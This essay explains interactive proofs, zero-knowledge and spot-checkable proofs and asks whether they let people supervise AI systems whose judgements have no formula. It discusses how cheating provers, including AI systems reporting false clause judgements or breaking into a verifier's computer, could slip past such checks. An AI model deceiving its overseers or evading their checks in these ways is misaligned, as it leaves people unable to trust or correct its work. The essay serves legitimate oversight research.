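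At the end, the verifier can be confident that the count is five without having found any satisfying assignments or worked out why there are five. The check therefore doesn't require two kinds of generative insight, finding the answer and seeing why it is right. It still depends on the third kind, because it starts from an exact formula for what to count.

### From counting to PSPACE

Lund and colleagues first presented their method for a quantity called the permanent, which is defined for any square grid of numbers. Each way of choosing entries so that every row and every column has exactly one gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. If the rows stand for N boys and the columns for N girls, and each entry is 1 when that boy and girl are willing to pair up and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of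 ways to pair everybody off. For a 20-by-20 grid, the sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products.

The verifier breaks a claim about one grid into claims about several smaller ones, then merges these two at a time. To merge claims about grids C and D, it asks the prover for the permanent of C + t(D − C) as a polynomial in t. This polynomial should equal the permanent of C at t = 0 and the permanent of D at t = 1. The verifier checks both values against the claims, picks t at random, and keeps only the claim about the resulting grid. If either earlier claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false. Earlier theorems had shown that a verifier who can check permanents can check every problem in co-NP, including the claim that a network has no three-colouring.

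The permanent also provides some of the best evidence that finding can be harder than checking. Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI published its own later the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, except possibly in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Yet a verifier can confirm the permanent's value in polynomial time. The theorem covers only this kind of circuit, so ordinary computers might still have a shortcut, and P versus NP remains open.

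PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about games, such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex on an n-by-n board. The first player can force a win if they have a move such that, for every reply, they have a further move, and so on until they win. Writing out a complete winning strategy could take exponentially many lines, because it has to cover every reply.

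Adi Shamir extended the method to these problems in December 1989. The alternating phrases "there is" and "for every" can also be written as arithmetic. For a true-or-false variable, "for every" becomes the product of the values at 0 and 1, and "there is" combines them by the OR rule. But each of these steps can double the highest power in the polynomial. After 20 steps that power could be over a million, and after 300 the prover's messages could be too long for the verifier to read.

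Shamir kept the powers low by adding dummy variables. Alexander Shen later found a neater solution. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing x², x³ and so on with x doesn't change the polynomial's value on any true-or-false assignment. The prover can therefore simplify after every step, and the verifier can check each simplification at a random point.

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the problems with interactive proofs (the class IP) are exactly those in PSPACE. So no protocol with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier can handle a problem outside PSPACE, however clever the prover is. This is because a computer with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, averaging over the verifier's random choices and taking the prover's best reply at each turn. This may take exponential time, but it determines whether any prover could persuade the verifier.

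The theorem IP = PSPACE doesn't show that the verifier needs the prover. If P = PSPACE, the verifier could solve every problem in PSPACE by itself. Aaronson noted in 2011 that nobody had proved P ≠ PSPACE, though he called it an extremely secure conjecture. It would follow from P ≠ NP, but could be true even if P = NP.

Every problem in PSPACE could conceivably have short certificates that nobody has discovered, in which case interaction would add nothing. But researchers have proved that interaction helps in a more restricted setting. Jauregui and Miyamoto (2026), in *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck*, consider a network of n computers that can communicate only with their neighbours and must confirm that the network has no three-colouring. An earlier theorem shows that a written proof would have to give each computer about n² bits, ignoring logarithmic factors.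 With sumcheck, each computer exchanges only about n bits with the prover.

### Reading a few bits of a proof

A verifier in NP may have to read the whole certificate. Like the Meta employee who looked up only some of the pairs, a mathematician who skips a page of a long proof may miss the only mistake. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992 shows that a prover can always write the certificate in a form that makes spot checks work.

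Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues state the result exactly in *Relativization*. Every problem in NP has a polynomial-time verifier that flips a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, and reads a fixed number of bits of the proof, however long the proof is. Every yes-instance has a proof that the verifier always accepts, while for a no-instance the verifier accepts any supposed proof with probability less than one half. Twenty independent checks therefore let a false claim through with probability less than one in a million.

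Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that reading three bits is enough for a useful check. They mention the PCP theorem and IP = PSPACE as background to a method for supervising AI systems.

The method works by spreading each error over the whole proof. Suppose that a proof consisted of two numbers, 2 and 3. The prover could instead send all 101 values of the line X + 2, which equals 2 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1. Changing the 3 to a 4 would change the line to 2X + 2. The two lines agree only at X = 0, so the change would alter 100 of the 101 values, and a verifier who knew the correct line could detect it by checking almost any value.

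In a real PCP, the verifier doesn't know the correct values, so it has to test whether the string is close to some valid encoding and whether the encoded proof follows the rules. The hard part of the theorem is making both tests work while reading so few bits.

A verifier that has read only 20 bits of a proof hasn't understood it. Aaronson points out that the PCP theorem covers any mathematical proof in a standard formal system, and that the conversion takes only polynomial time. This separates checking from understanding more strongly than the program that checked Wiles's proof, because that program processed every line. The prover still needs the original proof before it can convert it, so the theorem doesn't make finding a proof any easier. Because the theorem concerns NP, it also doesn't provide short proofs that no group of 300 friends exists.

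The prover also has to commit to the string before the verifier chooses where to look. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) say in *Delegating Computation* that the verifier must either hold the entire string or have some guarantee that the prover can't change it afterwards. Otherwise the prover could make up each bit after seeing which one the verifier asked for.

### What the honest prover has to do

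Soundness in these protocols holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Completeness depends on an honest prover that can produce the required messages. If it can't, the verifier will reject true claims, which is safe but unhelpful. In practice the prover would be a real computer, possibly running an AI system, so the amount of computation it needs matters.

In sumcheck with n variables, the honest prover evaluates the polynomial at a number of points roughly proportional to 2ⁿ, which is exponential but not much worse than counting the satisfying assignments by brute force. The program that reads 64 bits of input would take centuries to test on every input. If someone could write "this input makes the program misbehave" as a formula of moderate size, the verifier would need only 64 rounds to confirm that there were no bad inputs, but with the standard method the prover would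 have to do those centuries of work instead.

The prover may also need more ability than the claim seems to require. To show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the sumcheck prover must compute sums over all assignments, and theorists think such counting is harder than deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists. *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026) reported OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that deciding satisfiability takes exponential time. But a faster way to decide satisfiability doesn't by itself give the prover those sums. The disproof also wouldn't settle P versus NP, because a method can be faster than exponential without running in polynomial time.

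The permanent is an easier case because every mathematical question the verifier asks is about another permanent. A program that can compute permanents can therefore also prove its answers, by acting as the prover. Lund and colleagues used this to build a checker that takes such a program and a grid, queries the program, and concludes with high confidence either that the program's answer for that grid is right or that the program gets some grid wrong.

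Sometimes the prover needs to do no extra work. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check whether C is the product of two n-by-n grids of numbers, A and B. The verifier picks a random column of numbers x, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times x. For n = 10,000, this takes about 300 million multiplications, while computing the product by the school method takes a trillion.

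Goldwasser and colleagues wanted something similar for a much wider range of computations, with an honest prover that runs in polynomial time. They called such a prover a "muggle", the Harry Potter word for a person without magical powers, whereas theorists often call the all-powerful prover Merlin. One of their examples is a project in which volunteers search for large primes of a special form. A dishonest volunteer could report that a range of numbers contains none, and the organisers want to check such reports without repeating the search.

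Their theorem concerns computations written as circuits, in which the input passes through layers of simple operations to produce the output. Let S be the number of operations and d the number of layers, which is roughly how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel processors. The honest prover's running time is polynomial in S. For an input of length n, the verifier's running time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. If S is a million, log S is about 20, so the verifier can do far less work than the computation itself when there are few layers. The circuit must also be regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate it, because the verifier doesn't have time to read it all.

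The protocol applies sumcheck to one layer after another. Sumcheck turns the prover's claim about the output into claims about the layer below at random points, and the verifier merges these claims into one. After d layers, the claim is about the input, which the verifier already has and can evaluate itself. Even if the prover has unlimited computing power, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most one half, and repeating the protocol reduces this probability.

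Goldreich also describes a later protocol by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum. It covers computations that run in polynomial time with little memory, even if they don't divide into a few parallel layers.

These are called doubly-efficient proofs, and they have a restriction that IP = PSPACE doesn't. Goldreich points out that if the honest prover and the verifier both run in polynomial time, the verifier could solve the problem in polynomial time by running both sides itself. So the verifier saves time, perhaps a great deal, but only on problems already solvable in polynomial time. For harder problems, the honest prover needs either more than polynomial time or information the verifier lacks, such as a certificate it already holds.

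A prover's running time can also be polynomial and still be impractically long. For any fixed t, Goldreich gives a doubly-efficient proof that a network of n people contains no group of t who are all friends with one another. For t = 3 this is practical, and the verifier's work is close to the time it takes to read the list of friendships. But the honest prover has to handle a sum of nᵗ terms. For the Meta employee's group of 300, in a network of only 1,000 people, the sum would have 10⁹⁰⁰ terms.

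## What must the verifier know before the proof begins?

Anyone who checks a factorisation of 1541 by multiplying 23 by 67 knows the factors afterwards, even if they could never have found them. A verifier in NP likewise learns the answer. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, asked how much a prover must reveal to convince a verifier. They found that some claims can be proved without revealing anything except that they are true, and they called such proofs zero-knowledge. These proofs are the best evidence that checking needs no insight, because the verifier has no insight into the answer beforehand and gains none from the proof.

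### Proving a match without showing it

Suppose the prover now claims that two networks, G and H, are isomorphic. It could send the relabelling, but Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson give a protocol in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that keeps it secret.

Let G have the links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and let H have the links 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. The prover knows that G becomes H if 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 2, 4, 1 and 3. (With four points anyone could find this by trial, but the same steps work for networks of any size.)

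1. The prover shuffles the labels of H at random and sends the resulting network, K. Suppose that 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 4, 3, 1 and 2. Then K has the links 1–4, 2–4 and 2–3.
2. The verifier flips a coin and asks the prover to match K with either G or H.
3. If the verifier asks about H, the prover sends the shuffle from step 1. If the verifier asks about G, the prover combines its secret relabelling with the shuffle, and answers that 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 3, 2, 4 and 1.
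4. The verifier applies the answer to the network it asked about, and rejects if the result isn't K.

They do this 20 times, with a new shuffle each time. If G and H are not isomorphic, no network matches both of them, so at least one of the two questions has no right answer, whatever K a cheating prover sends. The verifier asks that question with probability one half, so a cheating prover gets through all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

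The prover must never answer both questions about the same K. In the example, point 1 of G and point 2 of H both become point 3 of K. A verifier with both answers could match every point of G to a point of H in this way and learn the secret relabelling.

### What it means to learn nothing

After each round, the verifier has a record consisting of K, a question and an answer. Goldreich and colleagues show that it could have written such records without any help:

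1. Flip a coin to choose G or H, shuffle the labels on that network, and call the result K.
2. Choose a question in the way the verifier would.
3. If the question is about the network from step 1, keep the record, because the shuffle is the right answer. Otherwise throw it away and start again.

Half of the attempts succeed, so 20 rounds take about 40 attempts. When G and H are isomorphic, the records the verifier makes alone occur with exactly the same probabilities as real ones. The verifier could therefore work out without the prover anything it could quickly work out from a conversation with the prover.

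Cryptographers call this procedure a simulator, and use it to define zero knowledge. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every polynomial-time strategy the verifier might follow, some polynomial-time simulator can produce records of true claims that no polynomial-time test can tell from real ones. (The simulator may occasionally run for longer, as long as its average time is polynomial.)

The definition covers every verifier strategy because a verifier might break the rules to extract information. In the protocol for showing that networks are not isomorphic, the verifier is supposed to send a shuffled copy of G or H. A dishonest verifier could instead send a network it had found elsewhere, and the prover's reply might reveal whether that network matched G or H. Goldreich and colleagues needed a more elaborate protocol to prevent this. In the protocol for isomorphic networks, a dishonest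 verifier might study K before choosing its question. But a shuffled copy of G looks just like a shuffled copy of H, so the simulator still guesses the question correctly half the time.

It is slightly too strong to say that the verifier learns nothing, since it ends up with 20 relabellings that it didn't have before. The philosopher Bledin (2007), in *Epistemic Lessons from Computer Science*, compares the verifier to a mouse in a maze with two gates. A cat repeatedly drops the mouse at a random spot and leads it to whichever gate the mouse names. The mouse learns some routes, but it could have learned similar ones by wandering in from the gates on its own. Unless the mouse finds a path between the two gates itself, only the cat's help can convince it that one exists.

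As with sumcheck, the records prove nothing to anyone who didn't see the prover send K *before* the coin flip, because the simulator's records pass every check even when G and H are not isomorphic.

### Zero knowledge for every problem in NP

Goldreich and colleagues went on to show that every problem in NP, not just those about networks, has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) describes such a proof that a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points differ. In each round, the prover randomly swaps the colours and hides each point's colour separately, for example by encrypting it. The verifier picks one link, and the prover reveals the colours at its two ends. The verifier sees only two different colours in random order, which it could have made up itself.

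A prover without a valid colouring must leave at least one bad link. If the network has 100 links, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of catching the cheat in each round, so after 1,375 rounds the chance of missing it is less than one in a million.

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so anyone with a formal proof of a theorem can translate it into a colouring and use this protocol. Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1986) also showed how a prover could give strong evidence of having a proof while revealing nothing about it. Aaronson imagined a mathematician who had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and feared the experts would steal the credit. The experts could become statistically certain that the proof existed while learning only an upper bound on its length.

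The result extends beyond NP. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe, then every problem in PSPACE has a zero-knowledge proof. In that case, a prover that can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a statement is true can do so without showing why it is true.

### What the verifier starts with

According to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, a verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works, and need only trust "the randomness of its own coin tosses". That is a fair description of how little the verifier has to assume about the prover's honesty. But the verifier also relies on some things that have nothing to do with honesty:

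- *An exact statement of the claim.* The verifier starts with a complete list of the links in G and H, and a definition of what it means for them to match. If a clerk leaves out a link, the verifier gets an equally convincing proof about the wrong network. (Whether an exact statement says what somebody meant is a further problem.)
- *A protocol with a soundness theorem it can trust.* Suppose the rules told the verifier to ask about H every time. A cheat could shuffle H and pass every round, and nothing in the conversation would alert the verifier. Somebody has to analyse the rules to discover the fault.
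- *Random choices that the prover can't predict.* A prover that knew the coin flips in advance could do what the simulator does, and match K to whichever network the verifier was going to name. Aaronson points out that soundness therefore depends on a physical assumption, namely that the prover can't spy on the verifier.
- *Correct execution.* The one-in-a-million figure covers only bad luck. Babai and Moran (1988) describe a randomised test that a composite number would survive with probability below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and note that hardware failures are far more likely than that. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the verifier's software accepts everything, extra rounds are almost worthless.

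These conditions affect how far the theorems apply to capable AI systems. Soundness holds however intelligent the prover is, but it no longer holds if the prover, even one of ordinary intelligence, has broken into the verifier's computer.

### Where the insight went

A verifier needs no insight to flip a coin and compare two lists of links, but it took a good deal of insight to work out that these steps would catch a liar.

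Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* illustrates this with a fable. King Arthur orders the magician Merlin to marry off 150 knights to 150 ladies, pairing only people who like each other. Merlin sees at once that it can't be done, but Arthur won't live long enough to check every possible pairing. Merlin then meets the mathematician Dénes Kőnig, who tells him to look for a group of knights who together like fewer ladies than there are knights in the group. Merlin finds 79 knights who together like only 78 ladies, and Arthur can easily check this.

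Next, Arthur wants to seat the knights at the Round Table so that no enemies sit side by side. Merlin sees that this is impossible too, but he has no counterpart to Kőnig's theorem to help him explain why, and Arthur locks him up. Merlin is as clever as before, and Arthur is as able to check a proof. Kőnig's theorem had helped them the first time because it guarantees that whenever a full pairing is impossible, there is a group like the 79 knights that proves it. People had to discover that theorem only once, and it works for any number of knights and any set of preferences.

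The real history of interactive proofs is similar. By 1985 theorists had defined interactive proofs, but they didn't know how a prover could show that a network has no three-colouring, or prove the other hardest claims in co-NP. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser published a result suggesting that a prover couldn't. They constructed an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works, and showed that some problems in co-NP have no interactive proof when the prover and verifier can both query it.

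That result proved nothing about the world without the oracle. But most methods theorists knew relativise, meaning they still work when every party has the same oracle. No such method could show that co-NP has interactive proofs. Babai and Moran cited the oracle as evidence that no such proofs existed, and Hartmanis and colleagues recall that theorists generally regarded a problem as hopeless once they had found oracles that gave it opposite answers.

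On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that a verifier could check the permanent by questioning several provers that couldn't communicate. Fortnow and Sipser's oracle had seemed to rule this out as well, and Babai writes that it took "considerable courage" even to try. Fortnow kept asking whether one prover would be enough. By 11 December he, Nisan, Carsten Lund and Howard Karloff had used the polynomial method behind sumcheck to show that it was, and they announced the result by e-mail two days later. Babai guesses that at least a dozen people then raced to extend the result to PSPACE, which Shamir did first.

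The oracle was no obstacle because the polynomial method uses the formula itself, which a black box doesn't provide. Perhaps the oracle was never very strong evidence. Hartmanis and colleagues point out that theorists had been proving theorems that don't relativise since 1977, but hardly anyone had taken this as a reason to doubt evidence from oracles.

In December 1989, verifiers became able to check far more than before, with no more computing power than they had in 1985, because researchers had found a new protocol. Since then, anyone with a formula and a suitable prover has been able to use the protocol without rediscovering the idea behind it. So people need the insight once for each class of problems rather than for each answer, although somebody still has to translate each new question into a formula.

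The insight behind a protocol doesn't have to come from the trusted side either. An AI system could invent a protocol and supply a formal proof of its soundness, which people could check with a program such as Lean. They would have to trust the program and their own definition of "sound", but not the AI. The need for insight in designing the protocol is therefore less of an obstacle to supervising AI than it first seems. We should also be wary of declaring some kind of claim uncheckable, since the experts of 1988 were wrong about co-NP.

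These protocols still depend on concepts that state what counts as right. The verifier in the network protocol, like the one in sumcheck, doesn't need to find the answer or see why it is right. But Goldreich and colleagues needed a definition of "isomorphic" to design the protocol and prove it sound. An AI system could propose a definition, but a soundness proof wouldn't show that it was the right one.

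### Conviction without understanding

Aaronson distinguishes three ideas of proof. A proof can be an explanation that makes mathematicians certain and ideally helps them understand. It can be a list of formal steps from axioms to a conclusion. Or it can be any process that can end in a certain way only if the statement is true. Zero-knowledge proofs fit only the last description, because the verifier gains neither understanding nor the ability to convince anyone else. Aaronson thought philosophers had neglected this kind of proof and asked for their help with it.

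An article in Scientific American concludes that "certainty does not require understanding". That is right if certainty means a very small chance of error. But as SciLogs' *The most unhelpful possible way to prove something* remarks, mathematicians would be furious if somebody proved a great theorem this way, because they value a proof most for the understanding it gives them. Unlike a record of coin flips, an explanation can suggest how to prove other theorems.

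Philosophers have mostly argued about a simpler case, in which a mathematician tests whether a number is prime using other numbers chosen at random. A prime number passes every test. If the number isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices will show that, so it has a chance of at most about one in a million of passing ten random tests. Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good reason to reject such evidence when they accept long, complicated proofs that may well contain mistakes.

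Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, replied that ordinary proofs are transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering the steps on the page. A reader of a probabilistic proof also has to know that the author chose the numbers at random. For example, 1541 is composite (23 × 67), but 242 of the 1,540 smaller numbers fail to show this. A dishonest author could pick ten of those 242 and publish them as evidence that 1541 is prime, and every calculation in the paper would be correct.

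Jackson (2009) argued in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that randomized arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. A suspicious reader can pick ten new numbers and run the tests again. Fallis accepted that mathematicians' shared aims matter, but argued in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability doesn't explain why they reject probabilistic proofs completely.

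Jackson's conclusion is harder to extend to interactive proofs. Readers can test 1541 by themselves, but they can't repeat the network protocol unless the prover is still there and willing to answer. Babai and Moran suggest partial remedies, such as using random numbers from a source everybody trusts, or having a committee with at least one honest member toss the coins. A published random string works only if the verifier speaks first and asks nothing more after the prover replies.

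Another objection is that a small chance of error isn't enough for knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be almost sure of losing, yet many philosophers deny that they *know* they have lost before the draw. Yacin Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2022), uses this comparison to argue that mathematicians do have a good reason to reject probabilistic proofs. But Easwaran had already noted that the ticket holder has the same evidence whether the ticket wins or loses, whereas a composite number would almost certainly have failed one of the tests. A cheating prover would almost certainly have failed too, so the verifier's confidence seems better founded than the ticket holder's, whether or not we call it knowledge.

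Bledin accepts that zero-knowledge proofs can convince people, but in *Challenging epistemology* (2008) he denies that they are mathematical proofs. He thinks the lessons people draw from them about mathematical knowledge, such as the importance of interaction and probabilistic evidence, are either old or misleading. This dispute mostly doesn't matter to people who supervise AI systems, because they need to know whether a claim is true. A protocol that catches false claims can be useful to them even if it doesn't produce a mathematical proof.

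Transferability matters more to them, because few people will run the checks themselves. Babai and Moran observe that when a student is rumoured to have proved P = NP, people ask whether the complexity theorist Richard Karp has seen the proof, and hardly ever ask for the student's name. If an AI company reports that its system has passed an interactive check, the public likewise has to trust whoever tossed the coins.

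## Do the proofs survive when the judge is a person, not a formula?

The verifiers described so far all start with something exact, such as a formula or a complete list of links, but much of the work people want from AI systems has no such starting point. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a language model that drafts long legal contracts. A lawyer can read any clause and decide whether it is acceptable, but nobody can write down a formula that gives the same decisions. Paying the lawyer to read every clause would be expensive, so it would help if the model could prove that the whole contract was acceptable while the lawyer read only a few clauses.

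### A judge as a black box

Complexity theorists would treat the lawyer as an oracle, or black box. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines an oracle as a fixed function that takes any string of bits and returns one bit, which we can read as "yes" or "no". Anyone with access to the oracle can submit a question and get the answer in one step. A proof system relativises if its completeness, soundness and efficiency hold for every oracle when the prover and verifier both have access to it.

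The function is fixed, so its answer to a question never depends on earlier ones. People are less consistent, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a check that the protocol prescribes. Ignoring these flaws makes the verifier's job easier, so a protocol that fails with a perfectly consistent judge is unlikely to work with a real one.

With a human judge, sumcheck fails at its last step, where the verifier evaluates the formula at random numbers. Suppose a lawyer's opinion, J(x1, x2), replaces "x1 AND x2" in the earlier formula, where x1 is 1 if a tenancy clause lets the landlord enter the flat and x2 is 1 if it requires a day's notice. The lawyer can judge all four versions of the clause, but if the verifier picks 7 and 10 as its random numbers, it needs J(7, 10), which doesn't correspond to any version of the clause.

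With two features, the verifier could calculate J(7, 10) from the four opinions, but each extra feature doubles the number of opinions it needs. The lawyer can't help by making up a value, because it would almost certainly differ from the one given by the polynomial that fits the real opinions, and the verifier would then reject an honest prover.

Sumcheck can't be applied to the lawyer's judgment because nobody has a formula for it, not because the lawyer is a person. If someone trained a neural network to predict the lawyer's opinions, its weights would amount to a formula, and sumcheck would apply to it. But the verifier would then confirm only the network's predictions, and a dishonest prover could look for clauses on which the network and the lawyer disagree.

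### Counting a judge's answers

Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, doesn't relativise. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved that if a coin flip decides each of an oracle's answers, the theorem fails relative to that oracle with probability 1.

Their example is to determine whether an oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the questions that are n bits long. A computer can work this out by asking every question in turn, remembering only which one comes next and whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd. That takes very little memory, so the problem is in PSPACE when the computer has the oracle. Suppose n is 20, which gives 1,048,576 questions, and a verifier has time to ask 1,000 of them.

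1. Suppose the count is odd, and the honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability above two thirds, as the definition of an interactive proof requires.
2. Pick a question that the verifier hardly ever asks, and reverse the oracle's answer to it. (The verifier asks the average question in fewer than one run in a thousand.) The count is now even, so the claim is false.
3. A cheating prover behaves just as the honest one did before the change. The verifier can notice only by asking the reversed question.
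4. The verifier therefore still accepts about two thirds of the time, although the definition allows it to accept a false claim less than one third of the time.

So the verifier is wrong about at least one oracle in each such pair. It fails for more than a third of oracles at every large enough n, and the chance that it is right about a random oracle at many lengths in a row shrinks to zero as the number of lengths grows. The argument doesn't depend on how the protocol works, so a cleverer protocol would fail too. If the oracle's answers came from a known formula, sumcheck could confirm the exact count.

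Chang and colleagues proved a similar result about claims that something doesn't exist. With n = 40, their construction divides some of the questions into about a million groups of 20. Each group can stand for a proposed advertisement, and its questions for 20 features that a judge has to like. If some advertisement gets 20 yeses, the prover can name it as a certificate, and the verifier can check it by asking the 20 questions. But for almost every oracle, the claim that no advertisement gets 20 yeses has no interactive proof. Fortnow and Sipser had built one oracle with this property in 1988.

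Chang and colleagues recall a theorem by Charles Bennett and John Gill that P and NP differ for almost every oracle. A solver facing a random judge has no formula to study and can only ask questions, so finding a successful advertisement is harder than confirming one. For problems without an oracle, this gap is still a conjecture.

### How far do random oracles resemble people?

Chang and colleagues wanted to show that theorems about random oracles are an unreliable guide to ordinary computation. Their best example was IP = PSPACE, which is true without an oracle and false with almost any oracle. They weren't writing about human judges, and their warning doesn't extend the theorem to them. When a task depends on a lawyer's opinions, those opinions are an oracle that is part of the task, so a theorem that holds only without an oracle doesn't apply.

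A better reason for hope is that human judgements have some regularity. A lawyer who accepts a clause will usually still accept it after someone fixes a spelling mistake. The theorem only rules out a protocol that works for every possible judge, so one that relies on a regularity in how people judge may still be possible. Someone would first have to state that regularity precisely enough to prove the protocol sound.

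The verifier can also keep the full power of PSPACE, for every oracle, if it accepts a tiny chance of catching a lie. For a computation of about a million steps, the verifier asks the prover for its state at the halfway point, tosses a coin to pick one half, and repeats the process on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, which the verifier checks itself, asking the oracle if necessary. If the final result is false, the computation the prover describes contains an error. Whenever a segment contains an error, so does at least one of its halves, so the coin tosses lead to a faulty step with probability at least about one in a million.

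This works with a human judge because the verifier never does arithmetic on the judge's answers. But the verifier would have to run it about a million times to have a good chance of catching a single faulty step, which is no better than redoing the computation. (In a debate, a rival prover that knows where the error is replaces the coin.)

### Tasks of ordinary size

The theorems of Chang and colleagues concern tasks with exponentially many questions. People more often delegate jobs they could do themselves if they had the time, such as reading 1,000 clauses. Here too there is a negative result. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, studied arguments, which are proof systems whose soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. An argument is succinct if the verifier does much less work than the computation it is checking.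 (ROM stands for "random oracle model", in which every party can query a random function.)

For ordinary computations, cryptographers have arguments that let a verifier check t steps with work that grows only as a power of log t. Barbara and colleagues proved that no similar arguments work for all computations that query a random oracle. In the worst case, a verifier checking t steps must itself query the oracle a number of times proportional to t.

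Limiting the cheating prover's computing power doesn't help, because it only has to run the honest prover's program with one of the oracle's answers reversed. If the result depends on all 1,000 answers and the verifier checks 100 of them, the verifier misses the reversed answer 90% of the time.

Zero-knowledge proofs have a related problem. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) imagine a company that wants to show a business partner that its secret molecule passes a series of laboratory tests. The laboratory is the oracle, and they prove that if its results are random, the partner can't be sure of the claim without learning which molecule it is, however many tests the partner can run. A cheating company could pick any molecule and pretend it had passed, and the partner would find out only by having that molecule tested.

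Aaronson's imagined mathematician could keep a proof secret because fixed rules decide whether it is valid. When only a judge can decide, this theorem suggests that the verifier may have to see the answer, though it still doesn't need to find the answer alone.

### A rule of thumb for safety research

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from AI, concludes from such results that a theorem about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. People are the verifiers, and they look like oracles because we can put questions to them but don't have them as formulas. Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both start from this view.

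The institute's researchers call this a heuristic, partly because they haven't defined exactly what counts as a result that doesn't relativise. They would welcome an exception, since techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. The heuristic applies only where the verifier relies on something like human judgement, so it doesn't count against sumcheck where a program can do all the checking. Relativising also isn't sufficient, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of an AI system's own intuitions.

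NP certificates still work when the judge is a person, because the verifier V can consult the judge while checking one. IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not carry over, so anyone who cites them as evidence that people can supervise AI systems on matters of judgement is relying on a formula for the judge that nobody has. The heuristic is less convincing as a reason to give up on single provers, because theorists can also restrict the kind of task.

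### When a few wrong answers don't matter

The cheating prover in the negative results succeeds because one reversed answer changes the outcome. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues considered computations that are ε-robust, meaning that the result stays the same whenever at most a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

One of their protocols would check a contract like this:

1. The AI system records a judgement on every clause. It sends the verifier a short hash of the whole list. Changing an entry later would mean finding another list with the same hash, which should be infeasible.
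2. The system proves that a list with this hash would lead to the claimed verdict if every entry were true. This step needs no human judgement, so an existing argument for ordinary computations can handle it.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the system reveals them.
4. A lawyer reads those clauses. The verifier rejects if any recorded judgement differs from the lawyer's.

The verifier could read a list of 1,000 entries, but the hash and the proof save a great deal of work when there are millions. The protocol separates the judgements, which have no formula, from the rule for combining them, which has one. The older theorems cover the rule, and random sampling covers the judgements.

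Sampling is enough because of robustness, which means that the verdict can be wrong only if more than a fraction ε of the entries are false. With 2/ε checks, the verifier misses every false entry at most 14% of the time, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance further.

A later question can depend on an earlier answer, as when a lawyer looks at the penalty clause only after deciding that a deadline is binding. One false answer could then change which questions come next. The definition of robustness allows for this by counting an answer as false only if it is wrong for the question actually asked.

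### A contract with 1,000 clauses

Suppose an AI system reports a judgement on each of a contract's 1,000 clauses and concludes that the contract is acceptable, and that this verdict would be right even if up to 5% of the judgements were false. The verdict can then be wrong only if at least 51 judgements are false. In that case, each clause a lawyer checks at random has at least a 5% chance of revealing a false judgement, so the chance that 59 checks all miss is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes 270 checks.

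Now suppose a single bad clause would make the contract unacceptable. The system could give 999 true judgements and one false one. To have a 95% chance of reading the misjudged clause, the lawyer has to read 950 of the 1,000, so sampling saves little work.

| Judgements in the task | Checks if a wrong verdict needs more than 5% false | Checks if one false judgement is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 950 |
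| 10,000 | 59 | 9,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 59 | 950,000 |

The numbers in the middle column stay the same as the task gets larger, which makes the robust case very attractive for large tasks. If the verdict stays correct only when at most 1% of the judgements are false, the lawyer needs 299 checks, however long the contract is.

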